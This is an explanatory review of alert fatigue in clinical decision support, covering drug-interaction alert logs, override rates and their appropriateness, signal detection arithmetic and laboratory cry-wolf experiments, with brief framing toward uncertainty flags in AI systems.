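# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support, and its lessons for uncertainty flags in AI systems

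## How clinical alerts work and what alert fatigue means

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they work, often inside the electronic health record. Much of it takes the form of alerts, messages that appear when an order or the patient's state triggers a rule or statistical model. An alert may warn that two medicines interact, that the patient is allergic to a prescribed medicine, or that a dose is too high. Clinicians dismiss most alerts, often but not always with good reason. Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts, including valid ones, caused by receiving too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Health care has more experience with this problem than most fields, and it may also arise with AI systems that flag many of their own outputs as possibly wrong.

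### From the order to the log

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, sees a primary care doctor about an infection. The doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and so raise the risk of bleeding. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger et al., 2013) describes how software handled such orders at 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software checked the new drug and the patient's active medications against about 5,000 interaction rules. The rules came from commercial suppliers such as First DataBank. A committee at Partners HealthCare, the practices' network, had approved them, and the network had refined them over the years to reduce false alarms.

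Combining warfarin with this antibiotic triggered a Level 2 alert, the grade for interactions likely to cause serious injury. The alert named the interaction and recommended a course of action. The doctor could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, she had to pick a reason from a list: she would monitor the patient, she would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a typed explanation. She could also order a follow-up blood test at that point. The system recorded both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the reason.

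Much of the research on overrides starts from log entries like this one, and the stated reason is the least reliable part of the entry. Slight and colleagues checked patients' charts for 121 overrides that they judged appropriate and in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. Only 43 of the charts showed the test within the time allowed, which was three weeks for warfarin's clotting test. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their colleagues may have kept the promise more often.

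The lists of override reasons are also poor. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected lists from ten American healthcare organisations and found 177 different reasons, with only 3 at one site and 100 at another. Seven sites offered reasons that could not apply to a drug interaction, such as that the patient was not pregnant, usually because they used one list for every type of medication alert. Prescribers picked such reasons almost 85,000 times in 2016. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the top item, or any item, to get on with the order. Still, a recorded reason may help in a malpractice case or spare the pharmacist a phone call, and having to give one may make the prescriber think again. The answers can also show which alert rules need fixing.

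A log can record an override even when the prescriber follows the alert's advice. In the same data, about 12,000 overrides carried a reason saying, in effect, that the prescriber agreed with the alert, for example that she would order the new drug and stop the old one. If she did, she followed the advice despite the recorded override. Similarly, if the alert for the warfarin patient recommends a clotting test, and the doctor closes the alert and orders the test, the log shows an override although she did what the alert advised. An override in the full sense means continuing without doing what the alert advised, and a log alone often can't establish that.

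### Types of alert, and how far they block the work

The warfarin message is a drug-drug interaction alert. An allergy alert compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies. Dose alerts appear when the amount or frequency falls outside a set range, and duplicate-order alerts appear when the patient already has the same drug or a closely related one. Kidney-function alerts use laboratory results to identify patients who clear a drug slowly and may need less of it. Other alerts don't require a prescription. Preventive-care reminders appear when something like a vaccination is overdue, and risk-score alerts appear when a predictive model's estimate of a danger such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) crosses a threshold.

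Any of these can be more or less obtrusive. A passive, or non-interruptive, alert lets the clinician carry on working. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* explains that the University of California, San Francisco, showed anaesthetists a message as a coloured notice at the side of the screen because a pop-up might have appeared in the middle of an emergency. An interruptive alert must be answered or closed before work can continue. A hard stop is stricter. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an alert that either prevents the action or allows it only if a third party, such as a pharmacist, overrides the block.

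The Boston system used all three forms. Its Level 3 alerts, for less serious interactions, were passive, while Level 2 alerts interrupted the prescriber. Level 1 alerts, for life-threatening combinations, required the prescriber to discontinue the interacting drug before going on. Wright and colleagues describe such hard stops as rare in practice, even for high-severity alerts.

Researchers use the terms for alert types loosely, which makes studies harder to compare. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must respond to, which also describes an ordinary interruptive alert. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* calls an alert passive if it needs only an acknowledgement, though many would call such an alert interruptive. It is safer to classify an alert by what the clinician had to do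 to get past it than by its name.

### Why there are so many

Most hospitals license a database of interaction rules instead of writing their own, and these databases differ widely. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. Together the three held 8.6 million distinct pairs of drug products, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three. For the same set of prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. Yet all three caught at least 99.8% of the alerts that a US government list of highly significant interactions would have raised. A hospital that chose Micromedex over First DataBank could therefore get nearly six times as many alerts while catching almost no more of the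 most serious interactions. The extra alerts may still have some value for milder interactions, which that list does not test. But Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* that the rules in databases then in use were overly sensitive and caused excessive alerts.

Suppliers have an understandable motive for including too many alerts. According to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because a court might hold them liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. It is clinicians who have to close the needless alerts.

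The US government then spent tens of billions of dollars to spread electronic records through an incentive programme called Meaningful Use. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, hospitals adopted the systems without the improvements needed to fix their known limitations. The programme required interaction checking, which Wright and colleagues say had weaker evidence than some other kinds of decision support, such as adjusting doses to kidney function, but was simple to install because the databases already existed.

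Local choices add to the volume of alerts. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* describes a 150-bed teaching hospital in Sydney that switched on every type of medication alert its new system offered prescribers, all of them interruptive, and soon cut the display back to those classed as severe. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month on the inpatient side of one large American academic health system, which took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds per alert.

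### What an override rate leaves open

A valid alert is one that calls for a change in care for this patient at this moment, as judged by stated criteria. An alert can fire as its rule specifies and still be invalid, as the warfarin alert is if the doctor has already lowered the dose and booked the blood test. Since an alert is either valid or invalid, and the clinician either follows or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes.

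| | Clinician follows the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid alert** | The patient gets a needed change in care | The patient stays exposed to a risk that the alert identified |
| **Invalid alert** | The patient may lose a suitable treatment, or wait for it | The patient gets the right treatment, and the clinician loses a few seconds |

An override rate counts both outcomes in the right-hand column, overriding a valid alert, which is a mistake, and overriding an invalid one, which is good practice. To separate them, a reviewer has to know how many of the alerts were valid.

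Three measures describe alerts independently of how anyone responds to them. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are valid. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing an alert that get one, and specificity is the share of cases needing no alert that get none. In an invented example, a clinic has 10,000 orders, of which 125 need an alert. The software produces 1,000 alerts, and 100 of them are valid. Its sensitivity is 80%, because it produces alerts for 100 of the 125 orders that need one. Its specificity is about 91%, because it produces no alert for 8,975 of the 9,875 orders that don't need one. Despite these fairly high figures, its positive predictive value is only 10%, because 900 of the 1,000 alerts are wrong.

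Two doctors could respond to those 1,000 alerts very differently and both have an override rate of 90%. One reads each alert closely, follows the 100 valid ones and overrides the other 900. The other closes nine in ten without reading them, and so overrides about 90 of the valid alerts and 810 of the rest. The first shows no sign of fatigue, while the second may well be suffering from it. But the second doctor's record doesn't prove fatigue, because she may have ignored alerts from her first day in the job.

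### The trouble with defining and measuring fatigue

Definitions of alert fatigue differ. PSNet describes clinicians who become desensitised to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond properly. Légat and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote a narrower definition, a declining response to one type of alert after repeated exposure to it, and add that the decline may spread to other types. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, includes elevated override rates in its definition. By that definition, the careful doctor in the invented clinic already shows one half of alert fatigue, which seems wrong.

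The confusion extends to measurement. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for operational definitions of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They searched for systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians, which they assumed would state such criteria, but only one of the 22 reviews they included did. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes the link between alert volume and clinicians' responses that research is supposed to test.

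Ray and colleagues then widened their search to anything the reviews had measured about alerts. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts appeared, ten reported override rates, ten reported acceptance rates and seven reported positive predictive value. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, which is the information needed to tell the two doctors apart. These counts describe only what reviewers reported. A single trial or cohort study may have defined fatigue more carefully, and a review of reviews could miss it. Several of the 22 reviews may also draw on the same studies, but Ray and colleagues did not check for this overlap. Still, if reviewers rarely record whether overrides were appropriate, much of what the field says about fatigue rests on proxies.

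The remedy for overrides depends on their cause. Ray and colleagues consider a study of outpatient prescribing in which override rates differed widely by type of alert. By their reading, prescribers wrongly overrode interaction alerts more often than other kinds, though interaction alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. They argue that fatigue would be a more likely explanation if prescribers overrode every type at a similar rate. Uneven rates suggest instead that prescribers read the interaction alerts but underestimated them, because of misjudgement or poor alert design. If so, making these alerts fewer and more specific might do little good and could remove warnings that patients need. Showing the interaction's severity more clearly might work better.

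The argument is a useful caution against blaming fatigue for every override, but it isn't decisive. It rests on the assumption that fatigue dulls the response to all alerts equally. If people instead tire of one type of alert at a time, as in Légat and colleagues' narrower definition, fatigue would produce uneven override rates. Tired prescribers may also keep some sense of which alerts tend to matter.

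Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a change over time instead. Reviewers would first set criteria for the right response to each alert, then use the share of alerts to which clinicians responded appropriately during an initial period as a baseline. Fatigue would be a statistically significant and sustained fall below that baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload, and the size of the fall would measure how severe the fatigue was. Ray and colleagues call these ideas hypothetical and suggest validating them by testing whether such falls coincide with high alert volume, low relevance and the proposed psychological causes, such as cognitive overload, desensitisation and distrust.

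The proposal fits the idea of fatigue better than an override rate does, because it separates good overrides from bad ones and requires a decline. But it can understate fatigue when most alerts are invalid. Suppose the careful doctor in the invented clinic tires and now follows only 60 of the 100 valid alerts, while still overriding all 900 invalid ones. Her response rate to valid alerts has fallen by 40 percentage points, but her rate of appropriate responses across all alerts has fallen only from 100% to 96%. Researchers would need to track valid alerts separately, and where few alerts are valid, they would have to review many charts to find enough of them. The proposal would also miss a doctor who arrives from another hospital already in the habit of closing every alert, because her responses would show no decline from the baseline.

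## Why frequent false warnings weaken the response to true ones

A doctor may learn to close every alert while using software that was good by most technical standards, then carry the habit to a new hospital. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell signals from noise, explains how this can happen. It describes a warning system by two quantities. One, d′, is the distance between harmful and harmless cases on the system's scale of danger. The other is the threshold, the point on that scale above which the system warns.

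Better data or a better rule increases d′, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. Lowering it catches more harmful cases but also causes more false alarms. The threshold is explicit in a predictive model. In a drug interaction database, it is implicit in how serious and well documented an interaction must be before the editors include it.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

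Positive predictive value depends on the threshold but also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful:

Positive predictive value = valid alerts ÷ (valid alerts + false alerts)

= (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a clinic's doctors write 1,000 orders, and its software detects harmful ones with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. If 2% of the orders are harmful, the software flags on average 18 of the 20 harmful orders and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of its 116 alerts are valid, which is a positive predictive value of about 16%. If 0.5% of the orders are harmful, the same software flags on average 4.5 of the 5 harmful orders and 99.5 of the 995 harmless ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 4%.

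The clinic could raise the threshold. The table compares three settings of the same software when 2% of orders are harmful, assuming that the danger scores of harmful and harmless orders follow normal curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Valid alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Harmful orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 80% | 19 | 196 | 9% | 1 |
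| Middle | 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
| High | 59% | 99% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 8 |

To make just over half of its alerts valid, the clinic would have to let through 8 of the 20 harmful orders. If only 0.5% of orders were harmful, just 23% of alerts would be valid even at the high threshold. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) similarly note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive automated detectors with very strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false. The same arithmetic applies to any warning about a rare fault, including an AI system's uncertainty flag.

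*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) argues that people who work with an alarm can get a fair idea of how often it is right when it sounds, but not of its hit and false alarm rates. At the middle threshold, for example, the clinic's doctors have to deal with 98 false alerts, but nothing draws their attention to the 882 harmless orders that the software correctly let pass.

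### Four explanations, and what each predicts

Frequent false alerts may weaken clinicians' responses for several reasons. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish cognitive overload from desensitisation because the two call for different remedies. Experiments on alarms suggest that people may also learn to distrust warnings, or reasonably decide to ignore those that are rarely right.

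Cognitive overload means having more information to sort than time or attention allows. A prescriber with six alerts on the screen and a patient waiting may miss the important one. If overload explains the weaker response, people should respond less as alerts and complex work increase, and recover when the load eases. The remedy would be fewer uninformative alerts, or lighter or simpler work.

Desensitisation is a weakening response to a repeated warning. If it explains alert fatigue, an alert should work best when it is new and then steadily lose its effect, even if it is valid every time, and retiring old alerts or changing their appearance should help. The primary-care records that Ancker and colleagues analysed fitted parts of the overload account better than they fitted desensitisation.

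Distrust comes from finding that past alarms were false. If distrust weakens the response, clinicians would respond less after false alarms but not after true ones, and their response would stay low even on days with few alarms. A new colour or wording shouldn't restore their response for long, though a run of accurate alarms might. Distrust can also spread to other warnings from the same system, including accurate ones.

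The remaining possibility is that people sensibly decide to ignore warnings that are rarely right. Suppose acting on a valid alert brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one causes a loss C. Acting is worthwhile only if the positive predictive value is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If the benefit is nine times the loss, the break-even point is 10%. A doctor in the invented clinic should then act on every alert when 2% of orders are harmful, because 16% of alerts are valid, but on none when 0.5% of orders are harmful, because only 4% of alerts are valid.

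A doctor who knew these figures could make that decision before seeing any alerts, so it does not require fatigue. She would also reverse it as soon as the figures or the stakes changed, whereas a tired or distrustful doctor might not.

The argument doesn't always justify closing alerts unread, though, because doctors can usually read an alert quickly before deciding whether to act. At a positive predictive value of 4%, a doctor has to read about 23 alerts to find a valid one. At ten seconds each, that takes about four minutes, which is well worth it if the valid alert prevents a serious bleed but not if it prevents a mild stomach upset. Closing alerts unread is therefore reasonable only if the valid ones mostly concern minor harms, if the doctor would have noticed the problem anyway, or if telling valid alerts from invalid ones takes much longer than reading them.

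### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how warnings lose credibility, which he called the false alarm effect. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which people were threatened with something unpleasant, typically an electric shock. The experimenter cancelled the first threat, then announced a similar one and looked for a weaker reaction.

Much of this work measured fear, often through heart rate. Hess and Breznitz, for example, had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half also did another stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task, their heart rates indicated less fear than those of people who had only waited. The experiment did not involve false alarms, but it shows a weakness of the measure, because heart rate can fall for reasons unrelated to whether a person believes the warning.

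For clinical alerts, what people do matters more than what they feel, because a prescriber can cancel an order without feeling any fear. In some of the experiments, people received three successive warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A appeared. After observing false alarm effects in both fear and protective behaviour, Breznitz varied the decision time to try to separate the two.

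These experiments also don't separate distrust from desensitisation, because people who have heard several false alarms have also heard several alarms, and either the falseness or the repetition could explain a weaker response. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls in Western Australian magpies* tried to separate the two by playing wild magpies eight alarm calls, either with a snake present or with none. With no snake, the share of time the birds spent vigilant fell from 59.4% after the first call to 9.1% after the eighth. With a snake, it went from 71.6% to 56.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

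If repetition alone had weakened the birds' response, both groups should have lost interest at a similar rate. The result therefore favours learned distrust. However, a magpie that can see a snake has a reason to stay vigilant whatever it hears, so the test does not fully separate distrust from the effect of repetition.

### How closely the response follows reliability

Getty and colleagues varied a warning's positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were true, and timed people's responses. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but were clearly slower at 25%, the lowest level tested.

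In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested whether people responded to alarms at all. They gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms ranged in urgency from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Only about 10% answered all or none. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the same students, that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

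Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy if a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Every alarm is then equally likely to be true, so the same response is best for all of them. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a true alarm is much worse than answering a false one, answering every alarm is better still. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe the same tendency in other decisions, where people divide their choices in proportion to the odds and earn less as a result.

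Most of Bliss and colleagues' students were therefore not making the reasonable decision described above, at least in its pure form. They responded to reliability, as that account predicts, but by degrees, which fits learned distrust better. The 90% figure doesn't hold under all conditions, however. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss's 2003 review of his own experiments found all-or-none responding in up to 52% of people when they couldn't check an alarm, and in at most 12% when they could.

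Manzey and colleagues then directly tested the effect of checking in four experiments with 256 participants in all. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also doing one or two other tasks. In different groups, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The researchers set these levels by varying how often real faults occurred, just as the invented clinic's figures change with the share of harmful orders.

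When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were true, most of them adopted one of two strategies that left many alarms unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could look at the underlying data. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but adding another task did. Manzey and colleagues had predicted that busier people would check less and would more often ignore unreliable alarms outright.

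Like the participants who could check, prescribers can usually open the chart and see whether an alert applies. On this evidence, frequent false alerts needn't lead them to ignore valid ones, provided they have time to look. Distrust and overload may therefore do more damage together than either would alone, because a doctor who distrusts alerts has a reason to verify each one but lacks the time when she is overloaded.

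### Acting when warned and relaxing when not

False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a system warns, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it doesn't. A doctor complies if she changes an order because of an interaction alert, and relies on the software if she signs an order without looking up interactions because no alert appeared. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* connects this distinction to the alarm threshold: people may depend on a system with a low threshold because it catches most events, despite its false alarms, or on one with a high threshold because it is silent most of the time, despite the events it misses.

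In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. At the invented clinic's middle threshold, with 2% of orders harmful, 882 of the 884 orders without an alert are harmless. The 98 false alerts may annoy clinicians, but they are no reason to trust the absence of an alert less.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people keep the two apart. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left the safe range. Each did 80 scored 30-second trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no aid, and the other three had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told the students with an imperfect alert which kind of error to expect.

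| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Time to respond to a failure that the aid announced | Share of true alarms that students agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | – |
| Perfect | None | 0.41 s | 96% |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 93% |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.37 s | 100% |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms responded to real failures more slowly than students with no aid, but they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge, which is sensible when 32 of 72 alarms are false. This is a drop in compliance, but calling it fatigue would be harsh. A doctor who behaved this way would appear in a hospital log to follow nearly every valid alert.

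The drop in reliance is harder to justify, because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure and students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They apparently kept watching it anyway and did worse at the joystick task. Their tracking error before any alarm averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Students with the miss-prone aid averaged 182, which did not differ significantly from 243, but misses did not reduce compliance with alarms.

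Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the spillover. The frequent sounds may have broken the students' concentration. False alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing its kinds of error. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster, though their slow responses are evidence against this. Only the second explanation supports the claim that distrust spreads to accurate information.

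False alarms did more damage than misses in the gauge-monitoring task, but this doesn't show that a hospital's alerts can safely miss more drug interactions. Students whose aid tended to miss failures could watch the gauge themselves, and they caught about 95% of the failures that it missed. A prescriber may be unable to catch a missed interaction because she may not know that it exists.

### Repeat studies and doubts

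In an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Frequent false alarms made people look more at the raw data and less at their other tasks, which is consistent with the loss of reliance, but Dixon and colleagues considered the study too weak statistically to be conclusive.

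Later results are mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite four studies that support the idea that false alarms and misses have separate effects, and three that contradict it. One of those three is the published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce reliance.

Research on drivers gives some independent evidence that false alarms do harm. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes and had to locate hazards. A warning sound that was 80% reliable sped up detection by about 400 milliseconds when its only errors were in timing. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the sound gave no benefit, even at 80% reliability. Hazard frequency also differed between the two experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

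Some researchers question whether frequent false warnings weaken responses outside the laboratory. *Crying Wolf*, from the Bushfire CRC, an Australian research centre on wildfires, criticises officials for taking warning fatigue for granted. Barnes's *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* notes that few studies have documented the effects of false alarms about natural hazards and that academics still debate them. Public warnings may be a special case because they are rare and failing to respond to a flood can be fatal, so acting on a warning can be worthwhile even if it is usually wrong.

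### From students to clinicians

Researchers in the laboratory studies controlled how often alarms were false, so they could be more confident that false alarms caused the differences in response than they could be from a hospital log. But the studies mostly used alarms that were true at least a quarter of the time. Manzey and colleagues say that in real settings it is much more common for fewer than half of alarms to be true. Only their condition in which 10% of alarms were true comes near the invented clinic's 16% and 4%.

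The students also knew nothing about an alarm beyond its track record, unless the researchers let them check it. A doctor can see which two drugs an alert is about, and she may know the patient and have prescribed those drugs together for years. Her overrides therefore needn't be random in the way probability matching implies. But she may be confidently wrong about which alerts matter, a mistake the students had little chance to make. A laboratory session also can't show whether people become desensitised over months or years of practice, or how they behave when an error could injure a patient instead of costing them a small bonus.

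Doctors also get less direct feedback than the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, who saw the screen flash green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. A doctor who overrides an alert usually learns only whether the patient came to harm. Suppose an interaction raises the chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 5%. An alert about it may be valid, yet 95 of every 100 patients whose doctors override it will have no such bleed. A doctor who counts each of those cases as a false alarm will come to trust the alert far less than she should.

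## How often alerts are overridden, and how often wrongly

Hospital system logs show that prescribers override most alerts about drug interactions. The logs cover every prescriber but rarely show whether a decision was right. To judge that, researchers have experts review patients' charts one override at a time, which is slow and usually limits a study to a few hundred cases. Reviewers disagree about how many of the overrides were mistakes, largely because they use different standards.

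### Override rates in system logs

Papers still quote an override rate of 49% to 96%, which comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. The software covered in that review is now at least 20 years old.

Two later reviews pooled studies of drug-drug interaction alerts only. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated that physicians overrode 90% of alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated the rate at 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

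The gap probably comes from the choice of studies. The 2024 review reports an I² of 100%, which means that practically all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. When results vary this much, adding or dropping a few studies can move the average by several percentage points. The confidence intervals show uncertainty about the average, and the rate at any one hospital can fall well outside them.

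Override rates can vary widely within one hospital. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists a study in which prescribers overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on the general wards. The grade of the alert also matters. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the software stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. Overall, it stopped about a third.

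Override rates can also be high when physicians are paying attention. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, physicians who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, so they couldn't override an alert by clicking a button out of habit. The pharmacist explained the problem before they decided, and they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

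*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The override rate was 60% for patients who had already had such a painkiller and 4% (37 of 949) for all others. Closing every alert unread would not produce that difference, so prescribers seem to have taken the patient's history into account, though the alert log can't establish whether they were right to be reassured by it. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where doctors routinely prescribe these painkillers.

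### How long alerts stay open

Logs can also record how long an alert stays on the screen. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed about 1.2 million alerts of the 75 most common interruptive types at Duke University Health System over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, and a quarter of inpatient alerts in under two seconds.

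Three seconds is long enough to recognise a familiar message, but not to read a new one properly or look anything up in the chart. In the laboratory, people who could check an unreliable alarm against the underlying data were much less likely to ignore it. Clinicians who close an alert this quickly aren't checking the data, though they may already know the answer.

These times are weaker evidence about drug warnings than they seem, because the researchers left out interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, which they could not time accurately. Most of the remaining alerts dealt with missing data, forgotten tasks, or billing and documentation. Only 4.3% were safety alerts, and those stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, against 2.6 seconds for the rest. Clinicians may have thought harder about safety alerts, but these were also more likely to require a typed reply or a menu choice. Alerts of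 any kind with such a requirement took a median of six or seven seconds. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* reports that clinicians spent a median of seven seconds on gene-based drug alerts, with a range of 2 to 68 seconds, but it covers only 26 alerts.

The burden in the Duke data was also uneven, so figures for the typical clinician can hide alert fatigue among the busiest. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them. The busiest 5% averaged 169 a month and saw 41% of all alerts.

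### What reviewers count as a mistake

To find out how many overrides were wrong, researchers have to choose which overrides to review, decide what makes one appropriate, and check that two reviewers would reach the same verdict. Each of these choices affects the result.

The samples are rarely random. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 out of 14,966. Their sample gives each of these prescribers equal weight and leaves out everyone who overrides less often. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) covers only intensive care overrides for which the prescriber chose the reason "Inaccurate warning". Prescribers chose that reason for 1% of overrides.

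The criteria differ even more. Some reviewers judge mainly by the pair of drugs. A physician and a pharmacist on Slight's team first counted an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain harms, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Others judge by the patient. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022), two physicians read two and a half years of each patient's records and decided whether anything needed doing before the next regular visit. By this second criterion, a risky pair of drugs would need no action if someone was already monitoring the patient.

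Reviewers usually report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two Swedish physicians agreed on 86% of alerts, but their kappa was only 0.44 because both thought that the great majority of alerts needed no action, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. They settled their disagreements by discussion. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But a high kappa only means that reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, which is easier with a fixed list of dangerous drug pairs than with a judgement about a whole patient. The list may still be the worse guide to what the patient needed.

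### Appropriate overrides by type of alert

Poly and colleagues collected 23 studies published up to 2019. The table gives the lowest and highest figures they report for individual studies, rounded to whole numbers.

| Type of alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
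| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Some of these figures differ from the ranges in the review's summary, which are 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, 0% to 95% for interactions and 27% to 87.5% for kidney alerts. The 63.4% and 95% look like copying errors, because they appear in the study-by-study results only as override rates. The summary also leaves out one study's figure of 12% for kidney alerts.

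Studies find fairly consistently that prescribers override many allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, and that reviewers nearly always agree with the overrides. Many allergy alerts are wrong because the patient's allergy list is wrong. In one case that Rehr and colleagues reviewed, a patient's recorded reaction to seafood appeared as an iodine allergy and set off a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Prescribers had good reason to override 40 of the 48 allergy alerts in that sample. Only one of the inaccurate allergy entries was corrected during the patient's stay, so the others could keep producing false alerts.

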